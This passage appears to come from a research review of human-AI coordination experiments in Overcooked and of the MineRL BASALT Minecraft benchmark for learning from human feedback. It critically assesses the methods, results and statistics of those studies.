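The researchers trained their *human-aware* agent by deep RL with the training clone as its partner. The clone's policy was fixed, so they could treat it as part of the environment, as Gleave and colleagues had done with their victim agents, but here both players received the reward. Agents that started with a competent clone often learned to let it do the work, so in every layout except Forced Coordination, training began with self-play and gradually moved to the clone.

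Each agent then played 400-timestep games with the test clone. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with agents like themselves and far worse with the test clone. They struggled even to match the training clone, a much simpler agent, when it was paired with the test clone. The human-aware agent did substantially better than both.

The test clone's own mistakes account for some of the drop. To measure how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the test clone, and its score showed roughly what a well-prepared partner could achieve. The self-play agents scored well below that, and the human-aware agent came closer. But this comparison favors the human-aware agent, because its training and test partners were the same kind of network, trained on recordings from the same group of players, and were more like each other than like a real person.

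### The planner that got stuck

In two layouts, the kitchen was simple enough for a conventional planning program. The first version, a *coupled planner*, worked out a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, observed what its partner did and planned again. It scored higher with a copy of itself than the deep RL agents did with copies of themselves. Its score fell sharply with the test clone, apparently because it planned for a partner that moved without hesitating, and people are much slower.

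A second version planned around a model of its partner. It did well when this model was an exact copy of the test clone. When the researchers gave it the training clone instead, it often got stuck in a loop until the end of the game and scored little or nothing.

The researchers attribute the loops to their decision to make every agent deterministic, which kept the calculation manageable. A clone that did something unexpected would do the same thing again whenever the situation recurred, and the planner would repeat its own reply. A moderately inaccurate human model was therefore enough to make a near-optimal planner almost useless. The deep RL agent had learned from the same kind of inaccurate model without failing so badly, but its training partner acted partly at random, so the comparison does not show that learning is generally safer than planning.

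### The user study

The researchers recruited 60 participants to test the agents with people. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The human-aware agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It did best in three layouts and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some cases, a person and the human-aware agent scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

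The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually stuck to one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with the person until she gave way, which a clone can't learn to do. The human-aware agent could lead or follow. It generally took the person's preferred direction when carrying onions, but stuck to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup.

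The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. With only 60 participants, a test with 224 residual degrees of freedom must treat each game as a separate observation, but five games by the same person are not independent. The researchers also removed 41 of about 300 games, some because the person did nothing or the recording was too short, and many others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they put the second group back, the human-aware agent still beat the population-trained one (p < .01), but its lead over self-play was no longer significant at the usual level (p = .06). The paper also gives p < .01 for the overall effect of agent type in that analysis, but the reported F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to p ≈ .018.

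### What the experiment left out of the assistance game

All the agents had the true reward from the start, so the set of possible preferences Θ had only one member and the experiment could not test the off-switch theorem.

The Overcooked experiment did bear on another assumption of the CIRL theorems, that the two players can agree on a joint plan beforehand. The coupled planner followed such a plan, and its low scores with the test clone indicate that a partner who doesn't know the plan can cause a large loss even when the objective is known.

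Carroll and colleagues suspected that the participants in the uncooperative games were trying to find out where the agent would break. If so, they wanted something that the agent's fixed reward did not include. A machine in an assistance game could have treated their behaviour as evidence of what they wanted, but the Overcooked agents could only treat it as poor play.

### The rival explanation

Carroll and colleagues raised an alternative explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a network trained by self-play, so its partner encounters a wider range of situations. The human-aware agent may have done better because of this variety rather than because the clone resembled a person.

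"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" argues that a lack of variety in training is unlikely to explain the networks' failures. Population-based training should also provide variety, but it did no better than self-play. The coupled planner can handle any situation, but it also did badly with the clone. Neither argument is strong. The population had only three members, which learned together and could have settled on the same conventions. The planner's failure shows that wrong expectations about a partner can do harm, but not that they caused the networks' failures.

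The researchers proposed a better test, in which a single agent would train by self-play on arbitrary layouts. The agent would meet many more situations, and might have to learn general ways of coordinating that people also use. No one ran a close equivalent for several years.

### Unit tests for rare situations

Knott and colleagues, including Carroll, Shah and Dragan, examined failures that don't show up in average scores. They borrowed *unit testing* from software engineering, where programmers check that a program handles each of a set of unusual inputs correctly. Each test put the agent in a situation with an obvious right response.

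| Type of test | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | A plate that the agent needs is on the counter | Pick it up |
| Unusual partner | The agent is blocking the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Unusual partner, requiring memory | The partner has stopped playing | Take over the partner's tasks |

A hand-written planning program passed 86, 95 and 75 percent of the tests in these three categories, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. None of the deep RL agents scored above 65 percent.

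Knott and colleagues tried three ways of making the agents more robust, using four new layouts. They started training games from positions in recordings of people playing, replaced a single training partner with a group, and replaced the clone with a hand-written model that plans its tasks roughly as a person would. They ran each test 50 times and compared the results with the agent's average score alongside 20 held-out partners.

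Varied starting positions improved the test results in nearly every category, but the average score stayed level or fell, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have rejected the change. Groups of clones improved both measures, while groups of the hand-written model generally made no difference or did harm, possibly because those partners were too diverse for the agent to learn from. A mixture of ten clones and ten hand-written models gave the best results overall, but it beat a group of clones on average score only because of one layout.

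One result supports the rival explanation. Agents trained with the hand-written model handled unusual states better than agents trained with a clone, but this advantage disappeared when both started from varied positions. The better human model had therefore helped at least partly by exposing agents to a wider range of situations. But all the agents still trained with some model of a person, so the study can't show whether variety alone would have been enough.

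### Varied partners in place of human data

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, by Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), introduced *Fictitious Co-Play*, which trains agents to work with people without using any human data. The method trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves three versions of each: one from the start of training, which acts at random, one that has reached half the agent's final score, and one from the end. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96 saved versions. Separately trained partners may follow different conventions, and the earlier versions represent people who are still learning the game.

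The researchers tested the importance of the unskilled partners by leaving them out.

| Held-out partner | All 96 versions | Only fully trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 soups | 4.7 soups |
| Various self-play agents | 11.2 soups | 6.9 soups |
| Agents that act at random | 8.6 soups | 1.0 soup |

Partners with different network designs made up part of the loss when the earlier versions were missing, but added nothing when they were present.

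Fictitious Co-Play also did better with the clone than an agent trained by Carroll and colleagues' human-aware method, even though that agent had practised with a similar clone. In a study where 114 people each played with every type of agent, Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than the human-aware agent, self-play and a population that trained together, and participants preferred it.

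This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human recordings, but weaker evidence that human data is inferior, because the human-aware method had little of it. Strouse and colleagues collected five recordings for each layout, compared with about 16 in the 2019 experiment, and both used half of their data for the training clone. The new clones nevertheless performed better than the originals in three layouts and worse in two.

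The trained partners among the 96 had all learned to maximise the same score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) found a layout where this causes problems. The cooks could make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes were further away. Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make onion soup. When the resulting agent was paired with a partner who collected tomatoes, it added onions to the pot, making a mixed soup that matched no order.

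Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, gives each training partner a private reward for events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. It weights these events at random, trains a partner on each set of weights and discards partners that behave too much alike. The main agent then learns to cooperate with the rest. According to Yu and colleagues, this agent scored higher than those trained with earlier methods when paired with clones, scripted partners and real people, and participants rated it the most helpful.

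The paper also proves that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. This holds trivially, because if the partner's hidden reward is always zero, every way of playing is equally good for the partner. A second theorem is that some distribution of hidden rewards would produce training partners good enough to bring the agent within any chosen distance of the best possible result with real people. The paper doesn't identify that distribution, and the random weights used in practice may not come close to it. Both results assume that people don't adapt during the game, but the participants in 2019 did.

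A reward that only one player can see resembles the hidden preference θ in an assistance game. But Yu and colleagues' agent still maximises the original score. It learns to work around its partner's liking for tomatoes, whereas an assistance-game machine would try to satisfy it.

### An adversary that cannot sabotage

The attacks on Go programs suggest another way to improve a cooperative agent, which is to search for partners it handles badly and train it with them. But, as Knott and colleagues described, the search would soon find a partner that blocks the hatch. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search in two ways.

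First, it has no control over the partner's individual moves. It chooses a list of numbers, and a separate network turns them into a style of play. That network learned beforehand from games between cooperative agents, and its weights stay fixed, so the adversary can't teach it new forms of sabotage. Second, the adversary tries to maximise the agent's *regret*:

regret = score of the partner with a copy of itself − score of the partner with the agent

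Suppose a partner passes onions over the counter and scores 180 points with a copy of itself but only 60 with the agent. The regret is 120, so this partner is useful for training. A partner that always blocks the hatch scores 0 in both cases, so its regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

The second restriction was also necessary. When the researchers had the adversary simply minimise the joint score, it settled on partners that contributed almost nothing, such as one that stood in a corner. Agents trained using regret did significantly better with a held-out clone.

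In principle, regret could restore a limited guarantee. If an agent's regret were at most *r* for every partner the network can produce, its score with any of them would be at least that partner's score with a copy of itself, minus *r*. But nobody has established such an *r* for a trained agent. A search that finds a regret of 120 shows only that the worst case is at least 120, just as finding an opponent that beats a Go program gives only a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The limit would also not cover people whose behaviour the network cannot produce.

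The researchers tested their method, GOAT, with 40 people in two layouts. In Counter Circuit, it was not significantly better than either of the two strongest earlier methods, perhaps because all three scored close to the maximum. In a harder layout with two possible soups, it scored 38 percent higher than the best earlier method. In both layouts, it also beat an agent trained with a human clone. The reported p-values are as low as about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of 40 people, so the statistical tests deserve some caution.

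### Varied situations without varied partners

Fictitious Co-Play and its successors changed the agent's partners, which also changed the situations it met. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the situations. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, paired them with one another, and saved every tenth state from these games. Each agent then continued training with a copy of itself, starting from one of the saved states. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training. No agent trained with another, although the saved states contained traces of how the others played.

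The table shows average scores for agents playing with their own copies and with agents from other training runs.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: other agents | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
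| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, not from conflicting conventions. The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap between an agent's score with a copy of itself and its score with other agents almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the score with other agents doubled but was still 71 points lower than the score with a copy, so something besides the range of starting states may matter there.

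None of these partners was a person, and that matters. Ordinary self-play agents had no trouble with one another in Cramped Room, but when the researchers tried the 2019 agents in the game's public demonstration, a person could stall them in that layout by leaving plates on several counters. The agents would stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down an onion. This fits the rival explanation well, because the agents knew how to perform all the remaining steps.

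To find out when varied situations are not enough, Gessler and colleagues designed kitchens in which only one player can see which recipe to cook. In some of these kitchens, that player can press a button that reveals the recipe, for a small penalty. In others, the only clues are the partner's actions or a signal after a correct delivery. Players lose points for wrong dishes.

| Source of information about the recipe (simpler version of each kitchen) | Self-play: own copy / other agents | Varied starts: own copy / other agents | Fictitious Co-Play: own copy / other agents |
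|---|---|---|---|
| A button that reveals it | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 64 / 46 |
| A signal after a correct delivery | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 35 / 6 |
| The partner's choice of ingredients | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 22 / 1 |

Self-play agents used private codes with their own copies, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter. Other agents could not read these codes and might repeatedly deliver the wrong soup. Varied starts helped a good deal only when the partner's ordinary cooking revealed the recipe. Fictitious Co-Play scored best with other agents in the first two kitchens, but its score was still low, and the researchers note that their population was small.

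These kitchens resemble the assistance game in that both players benefit from the right dish, but only one knows what it is. Under the CIRL theorem, two players can agree in advance on a joint plan such as a private code. The players here had made no such agreement, and the codes that worked best with a familiar partner hurt performance with a stranger.

### Self-play across many layouts

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the one proposed in 2019. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens in which the task is possible. They then trained an agent on these kitchens, leaving out the five original layouts, by self-play for 3 billion timesteps without human data.

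They first tried the idea in a simpler game, where two players have to reach different goals on an open grid. A player that always goes up works well with a partner that always goes down, but fails with one that also goes up. Agents trained on many arrangements of the goals scored 0.931 with separately trained partners on an arrangement they hadn't seen, compared with 0.955 for a player that responds perfectly.

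In Overcooked, the agent trained on many kitchens cooperated better with separately trained copies in the five original layouts than agents trained on those layouts did. The comparison included Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents from both methods scored zero because each had trained on only one layout. Extra training on a single layout improved the general agent there but made it worse on others.

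Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The general agent scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, even though it had never seen either layout and Fictitious Co-Play had trained on them. E3T, which had also trained on them, scored higher than both.

This result supports the rival explanation more directly than any earlier one. An agent can learn to work with people by training in many situations, without a model of how people behave. But the study did not include an agent trained with a human clone, so its results can be compared with Carroll and colleagues' original method only indirectly, through Fictitious Co-Play, which had beaten that method in a separate study.

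The choice of training kitchens may matter as well as their number. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a method that selects from 6,000 generated layouts during training, and tests the agent with a model of a human player in five unseen layouts. Selecting layouts by the agent's score worked better than selecting them by regret. In GOAT, regret worked better for choosing partners than seeking the lowest joint score, so it isn't reliably the better criterion for every part of training.

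### Which of the 2019 claims stand

The argument about the two trees still holds, because it follows from the definition of an equilibrium. No later method has given Overcooked agents a guarantee comparable to the minimax guarantee, and all the improvements have been measured with particular partners.

The finding that ordinary self-play on one layout prepares agents poorly for working with people has also held up. Strouse and colleagues confirmed in simulation that training with a human clone is better than self-play, and later user studies found that self-play agents did much worse than those trained with the best methods. But the 2019 paper's stronger claim, that collaboration would require researchers "to go beyond self-play to explicitly account for *human* behavior", now looks wrong for Overcooked. E3T and the agent from Jha and colleagues both learned through forms of self-play, without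 recordings of people, and both did better with people than Fictitious Co-Play did.

The rival explanation probably accounts for much of the original effect, though nobody has measured how much. Measuring it would require comparing a human-like partner with an equally varied partner that isn't human-like, while exposing the agent to the same range of situations with each. The human models have also been weak, usually clones trained on a few hours of play or less. A much better model might still help, particularly in tasks where one player has to work out what the other knows or wants.

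Carroll and colleagues also measured coordination by the score, which gives 20 points for a soup. This has turned out to be unreliable, because the score misses something players care about. In Jha and colleagues' study, E3T earned more points, but people rated the agent trained on many kitchens as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to work with. That agent collided with them less often and got out of their way, sometimes giving up a delivery to do so.

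## BASALT: learning Minecraft tasks from human feedback, from 2021

The agents in the Overcooked experiments all trained on a fixed score, which missed some of what people wanted from a partner. In July 2021, a group of researchers opened a competition with no score to train on, called the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks (BASALT). They described four tasks in the video game Minecraft in plain English, supplied recordings of people doing them, and left human judges to decide which agents had done them best (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Seven of the 13 organisers gave CHAI as their affiliation, among them Russell, Dragan and Abbeel. The others came from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland and the competition platform AIcrowd. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, had by then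 taken a job at DeepMind. He started the project because he was frustrated by the lack of good benchmarks for methods that learn people's preferences.

### The trouble with a hidden reward

Methods for learning from human feedback train an agent on demonstrations, comparisons or corrections instead of a reward function written in advance. Researchers usually tested these methods in environments that had a reward function. They hid the reward from the agent, trained the agent on feedback, and measured how much of the hidden reward it earned.

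Shah and colleagues objected that an agent can often do well in such environments without being told the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that makes the wrong moves dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity score well without receiving a reward. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, an imitation method that gave the robot the same reward at every step, whatever it did, still reached about a third of an expert's score, because a robot that stays upright for longer also tends to earn more of the true reward. A feedback method could therefore do well on such a test while learning little from the feedback.

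A researcher can also look at a reward that is hidden from the agent and try one setting after another until it rises. An engineer whose task really has no reward function can't do this. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the competition's organisers list the lack of a reward function as one likely reason why few teams entered, since entrants found it hard to judge whether a change to their agent was an improvement.

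The organisers chose Minecraft because players explore a world made of blocks and can mine, farm, fight or build whatever they like. Staying alive is very weak evidence of which of these things somebody wants.

### Four tasks and pairs of videos

| Task | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| FindCave | Explore a plain, find a natural cave and end the episode inside it |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it |
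| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, without harming the village |

In 2021, the agent took a picture of its waterfall by throwing a snowball, because Minecraft has no camera. Whatever was on its screen at that moment counted as the photograph. A program could easily check whether the agent had emptied a bucket of water, but not whether the waterfall was beautiful or whether a house matched its neighbours.

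Entrants could use any method, including handwritten rules. The main restriction was that they could not extract extra information from the Minecraft simulator, because engineers working on real tasks usually have no perfect simulator. The organisers hoped that having four different tasks would discourage teams from hard-coding a solution to each. They also reran the leading teams' training code, with a limit of four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback across all four tasks.

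Every entrant received a behaviour-cloning agent as a starting point. The agent had learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings. A network that predicts people's actions can be right nearly all the time and still omit an action the task requires.

A person judged the results by reading the task description, watching two agents attempt the task from the same starting point, and choosing the better one or calling a draw. The organisers accepted that the evaluation wasn't exactly repeatable, because people may disagree about the same pair of videos, but they expected a second round of judging to give similar results.

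### From comparisons to a rating

The organisers turned these choices into numbers with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games. TrueSkill treats each agent's skill as unknown and represents its belief about that skill as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An agent's performance in one video is its skill plus some random noise, and the agent with the better performance wins the comparison. With the usual settings, every agent starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.17. If we leave out draws, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

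Φ(*t*), where *t* = (μ_A − μ_B) / *c* and *c* = √(2 × 4.17² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A wins, Bayes' rule raises A's mean by σ_A² *v* / *c* and lowers B's by σ_B² *v* / *c*. The factor *v* is the normal density at *t* divided by Φ(*t*), so it is larger when the result is more surprising.

Suppose three agents have each made a waterfall. A judge prefers A's to B's, and another judge then prefers C's to A's.

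| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| After A beats B | 29.2 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| After C beats A | 25.0 | 20.8 | 30.7 |

Before the second comparison, C had about a 37 percent chance of winning, so its win was a mild upset. The win raised C's rating by 5.7 points, whereas a loss would have lowered it by 3.3. C is now rated well above B, although no judge has compared the two. The ratings are still very uncertain, with standard deviations of about 6.3 for A, 7.2 for B and 6.9 for C. In 2021, the organisers needed thousands of comparisons to bring the typical standard deviation down to about 0.7.

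They rated each task separately and then put the tasks on a common scale:

normalised score = (*x* − mean of all entrants' ratings) / max(standard deviation of those ratings, 1)

The 1 in the denominator prevents trivial differences from deciding the competition. If all the agents are about equally bad at building houses, with ratings only a tenth of a point apart, dividing by the true standard deviation would turn that tenth into a large gap.

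### The 2021 competition

About 300 people registered, but only ten teams submitted agents for every task. All but about five teams modified or extended the cloning agent. The scores below are normalised so that the average entrant's score is 0.

| Task | KAIROS (first) | obsidian (second) | NotYourRL (third) | Cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
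| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average over the other three tasks was about −0.05, which would have put it fourth. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the top three teams were so close that another round of judging might have ranked them differently. No team made much progress on the house-building task.

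*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) explains how the agent built by KAIROS, Goecks's team, worked. The team labelled 81,888 images from the recordings by content, such as a cave, a mountain, animals or open ground, and trained a network to recognise these things. A second network learned by behaviour cloning to move around as people do. Engineers wrote the rest of the agent by hand. In the animal-pen task, for instance, their program let the cloned network explore until the classifier detected open ground, then ran a fixed sequence of actions to build the pen. The agent had kept a map of where it had seen animals, tracking its own position by adding up its steps at Minecraft's known walking speed. It went back to those places and tried to lure the animals to the pen with food. Another script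 got the agent out of the water when the classifier detected that it was swimming.

The team then tested which parts of the agent mattered by having seven judges make 268 comparisons among the full agent, a version whose movement was also hand-written, an agent trained only by behavioral cloning, and the human players in the supplied recordings. The resulting TrueSkill ratings for how well each completed the task had standard deviations between about 1.2 and 2.5.

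| Task | Cloning only | Hand-written movement | Full agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Average | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The learned movement added 1.3 points on average, which is within the uncertainty of the ratings. The scripts and the classifier together added much more, judging by the gap between the cloned agent and the other two. Human feedback may still have been important, because both scripted agents used the classifier, which had learned from the team's labels. The study did not test a scripted agent without the classifier.

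The official leaderboard had no human players, so this small study by the winners is that year's best comparison with people. The agent appeared to beat people on the waterfall task, but the evidence is weak because the difference is about one standard deviation and the recordings came with no guarantee that the player had completed the task. Goecks and colleagues also describe their agent as 25.6 percent better than cloning, but that percentage is meaningless because TrueSkill's starting value of 25 is arbitrary.

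Obsidian came a close second with far less hand-written knowledge. It used much the same program for each task and learned from the demonstrations and its own practice, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning called IQ-Learn. Its network had a memory, which was important in the waterfall task because the agent learned to stay near its waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off.

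The team NotYourRL tried to learn a reward function from comparisons between short clips. It ran out of time to collect human judgements, so it used a rule that ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The resulting reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time in every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted one trained by imitation alone. CHAI's study of human biases had found the same gap between predicting behaviour and learning what people want. None of the top teams used the ten hours of live feedback the rules allowed.

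### 2022: starting from a pretrained player

In the second competition, every team received a network that could already play Minecraft. OpenAI's Video PreTraining model (VPT) had learned from a large collection of Minecraft videos, and one version could obtain a diamond, which takes many steps, in 20 percent of attempts. The aim was now to test whether human feedback could redirect a capable model towards a particular task, as it had done for language models. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 446 people in 63 teams made 504 submissions, nearly twice as many as in 2021.

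This time the judges also saw two expert human players and an agent that acted at random.

| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
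| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The pretrained model largely solved navigation. Milani and colleagues report that all the agents could now get around and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. They also report that performance rose from the year before, but the scores can't confirm this because normalised ratings are only comparable within the group of agents that the judges compared.

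GoUp won with another entry that relied heavily on scripts, this time by a wider margin. It used the pretrained model to walk around and trained image detectors on about 26,000 labelled pictures to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Hand-written programs handled much of the rest, including fixed routines for building the pillars, walls and doors of a house. UniTeam relied more on the demonstrations. It used VPT to find the recorded moment most similar to the agent's current situation, copied what the person had done next, and searched again when the two situations became too different. Voggite improved the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare actions, and added some hand-written rules, such as moving forward less often once the agent had started to build.

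KAIROS, the previous winner, had used scripts in 2021. Its new agent instead learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of videos and combined this with imitation of the demonstrations. KABasalt also tried to learn a reward from comparisons. Both teams won research prizes but scored slightly below the cloning baseline.

These low scores are weak evidence against comparisons as a form of feedback, which had already produced good results in training language models to summarise text. Each finalist had ten hours of feedback and four days on a single Nvidia K80, an old graphics card even then. KABasalt had also put much of its effort into making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software. With so little feedback and computing power, an engineer who understands Minecraft can do more by writing down what she knows than by teaching it to a network through comparisons.

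### The 2023 dataset

The organisers then turned the competition into a permanent benchmark. In *BEDD* (2023), Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues released the 2022 demonstrations and every judgement from that year's evaluation.

| Task | Videos | Hours | Average length of an attempt | Attempts that the player ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 97 | 84 seconds | 98% |
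| Animal pen | 2,833 | 89 | 119 seconds | 95% |
| House | 1,399 | 85 | 391 seconds | 92% |
| All | 13,928 | 361 | 99 seconds | 95% |

The retrospective on the 2022 competition gives the dataset's size as over 600 hours. The lower figure of 361 hours is probably right, because at 20 images a second it matches the dataset's 26 million image-action pairs.

Milani and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the player ended it, rather than dying or running out of time. This is a rough proxy for success. One FindCave attempt ended in under two seconds, probably because of a misclick. In 67 others, the player found a cave but kept exploring without ending the attempt. Milani and colleagues found such oddities in less than 1 percent of the data and list them so that users can remove them.

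The other half of the dataset holds 3,049 comparisons among 17 players: 13 teams, the cloning baseline, the random agent and the two people, who were members of the organising group. The judges were 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a quiz about Minecraft. They also had to explain each choice in writing and answer more specific questions, such as which player chose the better place for a waterfall and which seemed more human. A researcher with a new agent can compare it with recordings of these 17 players without repeating the whole evaluation.

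The benchmark's rules allow agents to see only the images on the screen and require human judges for the final result. But Milani and colleagues also recommend automated judging for early tests, and they added a fifth task, making a diamond shovel, that has a reward function. They had found that researchers need a quick way to tell whether a change has helped, and the original four tasks were deliberately designed without one.

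### What the judges measured

The judges' detailed answers contain information that a pass-or-fail test would lose. GoUp created waterfalls about as reliably as the human players did, but the judges rated it much lower for its choice of location and the quality of its picture. A program that only checked for falling water would have missed this. An agent can also do well on some of the specific questions for the wrong reason. The random agent did well on avoiding harm to the village because it did almost nothing.

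A rating does not show whether an agent completed the task, because an agent that fails to build a house can still win a comparison against one that does worse. The judges also see only a short video, so they cannot reward an agent for being reliable or penalise it for damage outside the picture. In the 2021 proposal, the organisers noted that judges might give too much weight to unimportant features. They did not consider this a serious problem for a competition, in which entrants are supposed to please the judges, but they said a real application would need to check whether the judges' opinions matched what was valuable.

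Repeatability seems to have improved between the two years, though it is hard to say by how much. The judges called 80 percent of comparisons a draw in 2021 and 28 to 44 percent in 2022, depending on the task. Better agents may be one reason, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with workers on Mechanical Turk. The two experts and the random agent may have lowered the share of draws further, since it is usually easy to tell an expert from an agent that presses buttons at random.

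The 2021 proposal estimated that human judgement would cost about $100 per submission. The 2022 evaluation cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per comparison and $870 for each of the 17 players. A laboratory that trains a new version of its agent every day could not afford this for each version.

Judging by the two competitions, BASALT did more to show the strength of engineering than to advance feedback methods. The organisers hoped that having four tasks would deter hard-coding, but both winning teams wrote scripts for all four. The benchmark still usefully showed that, under realistic limits on time and money, the feedback methods of 2021 and 2022 could not teach an agent to build a house that judges liked nearly as much as a person's, even when the agent already knew how to play the game.

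### Scores in 2025 and 2026

No agent from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published rating from human judges under BASALT's rules. The nearest result comes from *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, in which Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a new agent, Mirror, and several older ones in the starting worlds of the 2022 competition. They scored each attempt as a success or a failure by their own criteria.

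Mirror consists of two networks. The first is a video model trained on about 2,900 hours of people playing Minecraft and then on the BASALT demonstrations for the task at hand. It uses the agent's observations so far to generate a short video of what a person would see next. The second network, which starts untrained, predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. The agent carries out these predicted actions with some random variation. The second network then trains on the actions taken and their actual results, so even a failed attempt provides data on what some action does. After five hours of play, without any reward or recorded human actions, the agent achieved the results below.

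| Task | Mirror | Best earlier learning agent | GoUp's scripts (2022) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The earlier learning agents include two from 2025, JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA, which combine language models with vision and control. JARVIS-VLA found a cave in 36 percent of attempts and OpenHA in 45 percent, but both failed at every other task. When Ryu and colleagues also gave Mirror recordings of human actions, it succeeded in 91 percent of attempts at the cave task and 45 percent at the waterfall task, but still failed at the other two.

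The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that each agent made one attempt in each of 11 worlds. If so, Mirror found a cave in 9 of them, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 98 percent. Ryu and colleagues believe Mirror is the first agent to make a waterfall through learned behaviour alone. The 2021 retrospective casts some doubt on this, since it describes obsidian's agent as placing a waterfall and staying beside it, though that agent had simpler controls.

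These success rates leave out much of what the original judges were asked to consider. An agent passes the waterfall task if it empties its bucket and has the waterfall in view at the end, regardless of how the waterfall looks. For example, GoUp's houses meet Ryu and colleagues' criteria 91 percent of the time, almost as often as a person's, but the judges in 2022 placed GoUp far below both human players on that task.

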